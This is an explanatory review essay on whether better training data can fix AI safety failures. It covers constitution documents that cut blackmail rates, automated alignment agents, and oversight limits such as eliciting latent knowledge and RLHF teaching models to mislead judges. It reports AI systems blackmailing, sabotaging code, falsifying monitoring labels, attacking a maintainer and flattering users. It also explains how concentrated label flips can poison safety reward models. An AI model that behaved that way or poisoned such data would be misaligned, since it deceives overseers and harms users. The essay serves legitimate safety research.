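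The researchers trained a base model on these texts, then on a small set of generic conversations so it could act as a chatbot. Training on a large set of constitution documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These figures are not comparable with the earlier fall from 22 percent, because they come from one test instead of three and from a model with much less safety training. The rate was still falling when the datasets reached 350 million tokens, and the researchers expect larger datasets to reduce it further.

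The stories weren't written to address blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations with users. About 12,000 of them showed characters with what the researchers call good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm, while the narration described their thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misalignment on the honeypot tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have done the same, so it isn't clear how much the mental health theme mattered.

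A model could also learn to recite the constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave answers more in line with it and blackmailed less often. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the models trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap, so it had not fully taken on the character that the documents describe.

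Work by other developers, including OpenAI's training for beneficial traits, points in a similar direction. So does another Anthropic project, model spec midtraining, which teaches a model the content of its specification before the rest of its alignment training.

### Whether the gains last

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether these improvements survive the RL that follows SFT, using four versions of a small model. The baseline had only generic SFT. The other three had also trained on constitution documents, and two of those replaced the generic SFT data with high-quality conversations about either harmlessness or the model's values. After all four went through RL on harmlessness tasks, the benefits of the documents and the better conversations persisted, and the researchers concluded that they combined well with RL.

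This was a fairly easy test, since RL aimed at harmlessness is the kind least likely to undo safety training. Results from production models are more informative. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0 percent on the company's agentic misalignment tests after full training. But Anthropic also improved its data, RL tasks and rewards in other ways during that period, so the techniques may not be the only cause of that score.

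The researchers also changed the RL tasks. They took chat tasks in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. They didn't change the user's message, and the tools were never useful for answering it. Adding these tasks to the mix still made the model improve faster on the honeypot tests. The study's introduction calls the reduction in misalignment substantial, while the detailed results describe a "small but significant" improvement in speed. The direction of the result fits the diagnosis that Claude 4's safety data had been too narrow.

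### How much this evidence can bear

Kutasov and colleagues don't think better documents and conversations can replace well-designed RL or stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. Their tests cover a limited number of scenarios, and most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models. They also don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Anthropic tested its own models with its own tests, and other companies might get different results because the methods depend on Anthropic's training systems, evaluations and constitution. The researchers list replication by other laboratories among the work still needed.

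Leike dates the near-zero rate from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic trained that model on honeypots similar to the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Opus 4.5 is the better example because Anthropic did not train it on the honeypots. Its score could still be too favourable if the model recognised that it was being tested, though Leike thinks this had only a minor effect.

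Agentic misalignment has persisted despite a low rate on the 2025 tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* described simulations with frontier models from six developers, including Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. In the case studies, some models sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified labels used to monitor other AIs. The researchers were looking for such behaviour, so the cases are not evidence of how common it is. At least one related incident has occurred outside the laboratory. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

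Supporters of this view could reply that these failures come from new gaps in the data, which developers can fill as they filled the last one. They may be right, but they could say the same about almost any failure, since developers can always describe a situation the model handled badly as missing from its data. A better test is whether each repair also prevents failures that nobody had thought to look for. There is some evidence that repairs can do this, because training on the advice dataset produced good results on a broader assessment as well as on the honeypots, but the summer's results suggest that the repairs so far haven't gone far enough.

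### Small datasets and synthetic rules

The success of just 3 million tokens fits with earlier work on small, carefully chosen datasets. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues turned a large pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 curated examples, though safety was not their main concern. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary training data made their models much less likely to follow harmful instructions, but adding too many made them refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. In *STAR-1* (2025), Wang and colleagues applied this approach to models that reason before they answer. They filtered their data down to 1,000 examples with reasoning based on written safety policies, and training on these improved safety on several benchmarks with little loss of reasoning ability.

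Quantity still matters. In Anthropic's experiments, more honeypots and more constitution documents both helped. Small datasets probably work best when the model has already learned most of what it needs and the examples only have to show when to apply it.

Better data can improve separate classifiers too. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from large numbers of examples, which a language model writes using a set of rules about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. When attackers find a new trick, the developer can revise the rules and generate more data without waiting for annotators to label real attacks. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that experts had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards across many harmful requests. According to the company, newer versions also refuse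 few harmless requests and add only moderate running costs.

This is probably the best evidence that a safeguard trained largely on synthetic data can be hard to defeat. The task is narrower than in the work on agentic misalignment, since developers can specify fairly precisely which weapons information to block. The classifiers also still depend on their data. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers studied under what conditions someone could tamper with such a classifier's training examples to plant a hidden weakness that testers would miss.

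### When AI systems look for the fixes

If developers can repair safeguards by diagnosing a failure, changing the training and testing again, AI systems might be able to do much of the work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that, with little human involvement, reduced political bias, some jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August.

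Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked its score and tried again. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for.

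It is harder to say how many of these fixes changed only the data. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 94 percent used new examples built from templates or by a program, and 74 percent used the target model's own answers. But many also changed the training method, and Chen and colleagues don't count how many of the ten winning methods relied on data alone.

The winning method for deception planted a false statement in a prompt, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and trained the model to correct it before continuing. It also trained the model to accept a true statement in an otherwise identical prompt, so the model could not do well by contradicting everything. The training was ordinary SFT, although it adjusted only certain parts of the model. The method closed 82 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Anthropic's summary of the study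 gives 85 percent for the agents and 20 percent for human researchers, but the humans had to submit their ideas without testing and improving them.

Sycophancy was different. Chen and colleagues repeated the search while restricting what the agents could change:

| What the agents could change | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Selection of existing public data, with ordinary SFT | 6.0% |
| Any data they could build, with ordinary SFT | 4.5% |
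| Any data, plus training against a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Data and training method without these restrictions | 26.4% |

Changing only the data achieved less than a quarter of the best result. The frozen copy helped much more, because the agents could train the model to stay close to the copy's answers. In the unrestricted search, they also altered the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic before the model learned from it. Each row comes from a single search on one model with about two billion parameters, so the exact figures may not mean much, but the differences are large enough to suggest that better data was not what this model needed most.

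Chen and colleagues got a more favourable result for data with a much more capable model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only its training data. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one had only around 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, so its score doesn't reflect the new examples alone. Sonnet 5 had also been optimising for this audit, so the score is less impressive than the same result on an unfamiliar test would be.

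The choice of test had a large effect throughout the study. When the agents worked on prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads) guided by only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0 and −11.9 percent, so the model got worse on one of them. In a separate experiment on a larger model, the submission with the highest safety score, 48.0, was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed the refusal check scored 21.6. Without that check, the agents would have settled on the crude solution that audits of older public data had already exposed.

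The blog version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the evidence fairly because the agents could improve only what someone already knew how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such measure, and that automated work on it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

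## The view that no data will be good enough for systems beyond human judgement

Anthropic could train Claude not to blackmail people because anyone who reads a transcript of an AI threatening an employee can see what went wrong. Some researchers worry about behaviour that nobody will be able to judge by reading a transcript, and they doubt that more careful labelling can solve the problem.

People who hold this view argue that good safety data require an overseer who can tell good behaviour from bad. The overseer is the person or AI system whose judgement supplies or checks the training signal. As AI systems become more capable than their overseers, the overseers will understand less of what the systems do. They can still label the behaviour, but their labels will record what looks good to them, so training will reward behaviour that looks good, whether or not it is. More labels from the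 same overseers won't help, because they will repeat the same mistakes.

Suppose a model can give two answers to a hard question. The correct answer is complicated and full of qualifications, so overseers approve it only 80 percent of the time. They approve a persuasive wrong answer 90 percent of the time. A reward model that predicts approval accurately will score the answers 0.8 and 0.9, so RL will favour the wrong one. If overseers judge each answer 100 times, the correct one has about a 2 percent chance of winning more approvals by luck. With 10,000 judgements of each, that chance is practically zero, so the extra labels only make the wrong preference more certain.

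How far the model shifts depends on how hard training pushes for reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RL that multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the push. For the two answers above, this gives

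$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_0(\text{wrong})}{P_0(\text{correct})} \times e^{0.1\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before training. If the model originally gave the correct answer nine times in ten, it would give the wrong one 23 percent of the time at $\beta = 10$ and 94 percent of the time at $\beta = 50$.

These numbers are invented, and the argument's force depends on how often real overseers prefer a wrong answer.

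### When people prefer agreement

Sycophancy is the best-studied case. Shapira and colleagues examine reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on people's preferences. They assume unlimited labels and a reward model that can represent any pattern of preferences, so a shortage of data can't explain their result. If a user states a false belief and raters tend to prefer responses that agree with it, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and even a little training to increase that reward makes the model more sycophantic.

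For the reward model to favour agreeable answers on average, raters must favour them on average in log-odds, so strong preferences count much more than mild ones. Suppose raters favour the agreeable answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it 99 percent of the time in the tenth. The reward model will still favour correcting the user on average. This is mildly encouraging, since overseers who are sometimes very sure of an error can outweigh their own weaker bias, but they would lose that protection on tasks where they can never be sure.

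To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with known answers and added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As the number of responses to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, so the reward favoured correct answers on most questions.

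Something similar happened with GPT-4o, a widely used product. OpenAI withdrew an update to it in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user told the model that he felt like both a god and a prophet, and it replied that this was incredibly powerful.

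These cases show that training can amplify a bias in people's preferences, but they don't show that better data would have failed. Somebody knew the right answer to every factual question in the experiment, and OpenAI could recognise the flattery once it looked. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. To apply it, a developer needs to know which beliefs are false and have a reliable way to detect agreement. A model under training might learn to evade that detection.

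### Training against a judge who lacks the facts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people than at being right. One model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Another wrote Python programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

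The reading model trained against one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

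| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. For the first row, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of how rewards shape behaviour, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise.

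The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the misleading behaviour.

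Later work has considerably weakened the study's evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), inspected the code and found that the training procedure had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passages. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its reward could not depend on whether an argument was true or merely sounded true.

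Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model justify its answer before choosing. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the pattern they had set out to explain, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose, did not appear. That doesn't fit well with their claim that the missing text alone caused the pattern, since the newer model or the new prompts also seem to have made a difference.

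They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the procedure had cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They don't dispute that training for human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but they object that Wen and colleagues did not show how strong it is in a realistic training process.

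Their correction also makes the study more relevant to the future than its designers intended, because a reward model that has never seen the passage is a good stand-in for an overseer who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer. The model became more persuasive but no more accurate with such a judge, and it became more accurate when the judge could see the evidence. Both results fit the argument from the limits of oversight, but neither shows when people will lack the knowledge to judge a system's answers.

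### A model that reports what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of the problem in which the model has information that its overseers lack. Its example is the SmartVault, a building whose AI system protects a diamond. The system considers many plans and predicts what the security camera would show after each one. People can't follow the more complicated plans, so they judge them by the predicted video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, will look as good as one that stops the thief.

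The system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the false picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues ask how developers could train it to report the tampering. The obvious method is to add a "reporter" that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" and to train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

But at least two reporters would score perfectly on those cases. The direct translator puts the system's conclusions about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. They agree whenever people can tell what happened. When the system finds a way to fool the camera that no person would notice, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the labels contain systematic mistakes, the human simulator will score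 better in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues then try to improve the data. First, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and label the results using their knowledge of what they did. This would catch a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a human could invent. Second, AI assistants could teach the operator more science so that the labels cover cleverer tricks, but the system might still exploit a fact about transistors that even the assisted operator doesn't know. Third, people could adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the video, but that model may have no concept of a diamond, and they could then label only the video itself.

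The main difficulty is that training could produce the human simulator even from perfect labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies for label errors, such as training an AI critic to point out reasons for doubt and rechecking labels that influence the reporter unusually strongly. They think even an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable. But something other than the data would still have to favour the honest reporter, and attempts to provide this have also had problems. For example, Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, which a human simulator could satisfy by using that state as a source of random numbers.

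Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, but they conclude that correct labels can't guarantee this. They do not predict that real systems will become human simulators.

### Alignment on "easy mode"

Several of the researchers who see current progress most closely accept this argument. Leike bases his case for better data on how easily Anthropic stopped the blackmail, but in the same essay, *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode". They can read a model's outputs and use what they learn to write training data and check progress. He expects that once they no longer understand what a model is doing on many tasks, the work will feel like improving a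 score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust.

Leike also reports that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success, although much of its research on overseeing stronger models focused on them. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks Anthropic has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model reason about them add little. If so, the available tasks may partly explain the lack of progress, and that lack is weaker evidence for a permanent limit than it first appears.

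Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models fairly well aligned and expects developers to cope with problems they can easily detect. But when a system is smarter than its overseers, they have no reliable way to tell whether it behaved well, so they can't find a fault and then work on fixing it. As of November 2025, he thought developers had not really faced this problem. They sometimes needed AI help with long transcripts, but only because of the volume.

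The failures seen so far were also easy to recognise. Models that tried blackmail usually wrote down their reasons, and researchers could provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios. Hubinger expects later models to hide such motives better, so he wants developers to study models' internal processing as well as their behaviour. A more capable model can better disguise its intentions in how it behaves during a test, but he sees no comparable reason why it should be better at keeping them out of its internal processing. If he is right, the limit applies mainly to labels based on behaviour, and measurements of internal processing might supply better labels.

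Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are "qualitatively very superhuman". He also said that basic methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected.

Leike's optimism and his warning don't contradict each other, because they concern different levels of capability. Developers may reach the limit of human judgement in some areas long before others. For example, a model's computer security work may be beyond its overseers' judgement while they can still easily judge how it treats a customer.

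### Judging may be easier than producing

One reply is that overseers don't need to match a system's ability, because judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it. A person who can't factor a large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them, and someone who can't design a bridge may still be able to tell when one has failed.

This works when the output contains what the judge needs to know. In the SmartVault, the video is easy to judge but doesn't show the theft. Programs are an intermediate case. People can run a program they couldn't write, but the judges in the pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests, while the dataset had an average of 34 per problem. More time would probably have helped them, but not necessarily with a weakness that appears only under conditions they had never thought to test.

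The reply also assumes that judging stays reliable when a model trains against the judge. Even if overseers in the example with approval rates of 80 and 90 percent were much better at judging answers than at writing them, RL would still favour the wrong answer, because it exploits the cases they misjudge. Being better at judging than at writing helps only if the remaining mistakes are too rare, or too hard for the model to find, to affect training.

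### AI can assist the overseers

Overseers may be able to use AI to help them judge. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) listed AI-assisted evaluation as part of OpenAI's approach. An assistant might point out errors or divide a large task into parts that a person can check. In another method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Experiments have begun to measure how much weak or assisted overseers can achieve.

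Using an AI assistant to help people judge another system's work moves part of the problem to the assistant. If developers train the assistant on people's approval, it may learn to give explanations that convince people even when they are wrong. Breaking a task into small parts can reduce this risk, as long as people can judge each part and combine the results correctly. Meeting those conditions seems more realistic for a long proof than for a decision about which research programme to pursue.

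Christiano and colleagues set this worry aside by assuming that the assistants are honest and do their best to explain what they know. They still find a possible gap, because a system can learn to predict something without learning to explain it. A future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost far less to train than one that could explain why a protein folds as it does. Developers who could afford only the first would have good predictions that neither they nor their assistants understood. No one knows whether the gap would be large in practice, and even partial explanations might catch many dangerous actions.

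### Aligning a human-level researcher first

Another reply is a plan that does not require people to oversee a superintelligent system. Leike described it in July 2023, when he was at OpenAI, in the AXRP episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Developers would train an AI system to do alignment research at roughly human level, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. In his 2026 essay, he says the system must be as good as human researchers at this work and aligned enough that they trust it more than themselves. He expects the researchers to be able to read and understand what it does, because alignment research is their own field.

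The plan demands much less of its training data than aligning a superintelligence directly would. Developers can collect examples from human researchers, and in some areas they can measure the results. For example, automated audits measure the behaviour of production models, and AI systems can test safeguards by attacking them. Where judgement is harder to measure, Leike suggests training on examples of good research taste, or letting models try many ideas and keeping the best findings. Even if taste proved impossible to automate, people could supply it while AI did the engineering.

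It is less clear how much this covers. In January 2026, Leike wrote that decisions based on taste took up only a very small fraction of his team's time. In a post on X that April, Leike (2026) said that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. Both can be true, since an hour-long decision may determine whether a month of experiments measured anything useful. If so, the areas with good measures may not be the ones where success matters most to the plan.

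Hubinger supports the plan but thinks people still need to work on the hardest problems now. The automated researcher has to be aligned first, which may require solving some of those problems. He expects automation to be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the research when they reach the hard parts. They also need experience with those parts to know what to ask of the system and to judge its work. The system might also take a long time to find a solution, and competing developers might not wait.

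Human-level work could still contain the unnoticed errors that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns of. These errors could lead to a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, raised a related objection in a reply to Leike's essay. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model may share the same blind spots, which could affect many small decisions that nobody has time to check individually, from how to structure code to which results to plot.

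Leike proposes having models replicate their most interesting results many times. This would catch accidents and lucky results, but copies of a model that share a mistaken assumption could all confirm the same wrong conclusion. People could catch some of these errors as long as they evaluate the important results themselves. That takes time, and Leike warns that automated research may speed up AI progress so much that little time remains.

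## Do models average out errors in the data or learn them?

The model Song and colleagues trained usually handled a mislabeled request correctly when similar requests were labeled correctly. How well a model can do this depends on which examples are mislabeled.

The arithmetic is easiest to see with preference data. Suppose careful annotators would prefer a refusal to a harmful answer with probability $p$, and each label then has a chance $e$ of flipping. The dataset records the refusal as better if annotators preferred it and the label didn't flip, or if they preferred the harmful answer and the label did flip. The recorded preference is therefore

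$$p_{\text{recorded}} = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and a fifth of the labels flip at random, the recorded preference falls to 0.74. That is still above one half, so a reward model trained on enough of these labels will score the refusal higher.

Now suppose the errors all fall on one tenth of the dataset, and that a model can recognise this tenth, perhaps because every request in it mentions a school project. If 80 percent of the labels there are flipped, the recorded preference for refusing these requests is 0.26, so the model learns to prefer the harmful answer to them. Only 8 percent of all labels are wrong in this dataset, yet the model learned the correct preference everywhere from the dataset with 20 percent wrong labels.

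Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows where the threshold lies:

$$p_{\text{recorded}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Label errors move the learned preference closer to an even split, and they reverse it only when the error rate $e$ is above one half. So the overall error rate matters less than whether most labels are wrong for any recognisable kind of request.

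Random errors still increase the number of labels a model needs to learn the same preference, roughly in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate. The model needs about 2.8 times as many labels at an error rate of 20 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent. Developers can collect enough labels for common requests, but a rare kind of request may have only a handful. If each label has a 26 percent chance of favouring the harmful answer, the majority of three labels will be wrong about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent for 25 labels.

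Random errors also weaken strong preferences more than mild ones. If annotators prefer a refusal 99.9 percent of the time and a writing style 80 percent of the time, the reward model's formula implies score gaps of 6.9 and 1.4 with clean labels, a ratio of about five to one. If 20 percent of labels flip, the gaps shrink to 1.4 and 0.75, a ratio of less than two to one. The reward model still ranks both pairs correctly, but during RL a more attractive style could now offset much of the penalty for a harmful response.

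### Scattered errors

Experiments that deliberately add random errors mostly fit this arithmetic. In 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 percent of their best accuracy. Accuracy generally held up until the flip rate reached 30 to 40 percent.

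The reward models did become less confident as more labels were flipped. The probability they gave to the better response moved towards 0.5, as the formula predicts. This drift was fastest for HH-RLHF and one other dataset, and Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF already contained more errors. Existing errors would add to those introduced by flipping. If 20 percent of labels were already wrong, flipping 30 percent of all labels at random would leave 38 percent wrong, close to the point at which accuracy starts to fall.

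The lowest figure, 78.9 percent, came from a 7-billion-parameter base model trained on HH-RLHF, while a 350-million-parameter model kept 88.6 percent on the same data. Larger models therefore don't always average out errors better. A chat version of the larger model kept 92.7 percent, perhaps because it had already learned much of what the labels were meant to teach. However, its developer had trained it on part of HH-RLHF, which confounds the comparison.

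Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a more recent test on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rate on a seven-step scale how much better one response is than another. They replaced some of the ratings with random ones, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result, and measured how often it picked the better response on two benchmarks. Because a random rating often favours the better response by chance, the second column of the table estimates how many labels ended up favouring the wrong one.

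| Ratings replaced | Labels favouring the wrong response | RewardBench, average | RewardBench, safety | RM-Bench, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| 25% | about 11% | 80.4% | 88.5% | 83.9% |
| 50% | about 21% | 75.7% | 87.8% | 82.6% |
| 75% | about 32% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 81.5% |
| 100% | about 43% | 53.2% | 48.0% | 39.8% |

With 25 percent noise, the average score matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by almost four points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at that noise level matches the baseline. Safety held up better than most other skills, and they suggest that safety preferences give a clearer signal. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, since the model's reasoning score was ten points higher with 75 percent of ratings replaced than with 50 percent.

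The row for 50 percent is some evidence against the strong claim that a safeguard can't be better than its data. About 21 percent of the labels favoured the wrong response, but the model chose wrongly in only 12.2 percent of RewardBench's safety comparisons. The benchmark's pairs come from other sources and may be easier than the training pairs, so this doesn't quite refute the claim. But the result would be surprising if models simply reproduced the errors in their labels.

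The researchers also tested what they call systematic shift noise, and performance barely changed even when it affected every label. The name is misleading because each rating moved one step up or down at random. "Much better" might become "better" but would never become "worse". A test like this therefore can't show how a model handles consistent mistakes about which response is safer.

### The same number of errors in one place

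Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) make the more direct comparison in *SAFER*. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two public safety datasets and flipped between 0.5 and 5 percent of the labels. They chose the pairs at random in one condition and, in another, concentrated the flips on the pairs that contributed most to what the model learned about safety. The table gives the reward models' safety scores on RewardBench.

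| Labels flipped | 1B model, random | 1B model, concentrated | 3B model, random | 3B model, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 93.9 | 82.2 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 93.9 | 75.1 |

Random flips made almost no difference to safety at any of these rates. Concentrated flips lowered the smaller model's safety score by nine points when they affected 0.5 percent of the data, or about 500 pairs. At 5 percent, the model's score for ordinary chat was slightly higher than before the flips (91.3 compared with 89.4), so a developer who checked only general quality would have had no warning.

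Shi and colleagues deliberately picked the most damaging pairs, which tired annotators wouldn't do, so their experiment is best read as showing how much harm a small number of errors can do. Real errors probably fall between the two conditions, since annotators don't misjudge requests at random but don't aim for the worst cases either. There is little public evidence about where in that range they fall. Audits like those that found faults in HH-RLHF and BeaverTails usually report one error rate for a whole dataset, and the table shows that datasets with the same rate can produce very different safeguards.

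### What a correction has to assume

If the error rate is known, the formula can run in reverse:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{recorded}} - e}{1-2e}$$

Given a recorded preference of 0.74 and an error rate of 0.2, the formula recovers the original preference of 0.9. This works only if the error rate is right for the requests in question. In the school projects example, a developer who knew only that 8 percent of all labels were wrong would enter a recorded preference of 0.26 and an error rate of 0.08 and get 0.21, making the model slightly more confident in the wrong answer. With the true error rate for these requests, 0.8, the formula returns 0.9.

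The simplest noise-aware training has a similar weakness. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of DPO that assumes every label has the same small chance $\epsilon$ of being flipped. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards complete certainty that the chosen response is better, while this version aims for a probability of $1-\epsilon$. This helps with scattered errors because it stops the model from becoming too sure of any one label. Where most labels are wrong, the model still learns the wrong preference, but with less confidence.

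Other methods are designed to find the wrong labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare each label with the reward model's scores for similar examples. At each training step, their method matches labels to scores with the smallest total mismatch, which is larger when the texts differ in meaning or the label and score disagree. The method can leave a set share of the examples unmatched, and the model doesn't learn from those. The unmatched examples tend to be those whose labels contradict their neighbours.

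To test this, Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured how well the reward models predicted the original labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean squared error fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057. The gains were smaller when they used the reward models to train two chatbots with RL. On HarmBench, one chatbot's safety score rose from 72.7 to 74.5 percent and the other's from 95.3 to 96.5 percent, according to an AI judge.

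The method assumes that a developer knows the error rate roughly, because the best share of examples to keep is about one minus that rate. It also assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours better than wrong ones do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this second assumption may fail in adversarial settings, where errors imitate the regular patterns of correct labels. Annotators who share a misunderstanding could cause the same problem.

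The experiment can't reveal such errors. Pan and colleagues treated the original labels as correct because an automated check had flagged only 1.44 percent of them in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 38.97 percent in HH-RLHF. But such a check can miss a consistent mistake, as happened with the scanned documents, and models would then have scored higher on the test for learning it.

A method that drops labels for disagreeing with those on similar requests could also remove correct labels. A student who wants to test her own router may use nearly the same words as someone who wants to break into a neighbour's. If refusal is the correct answer to most requests with that wording, a correct label in favour of helping the student will look like an error. Dropping such labels would remove examples that teach a model when not to refuse.

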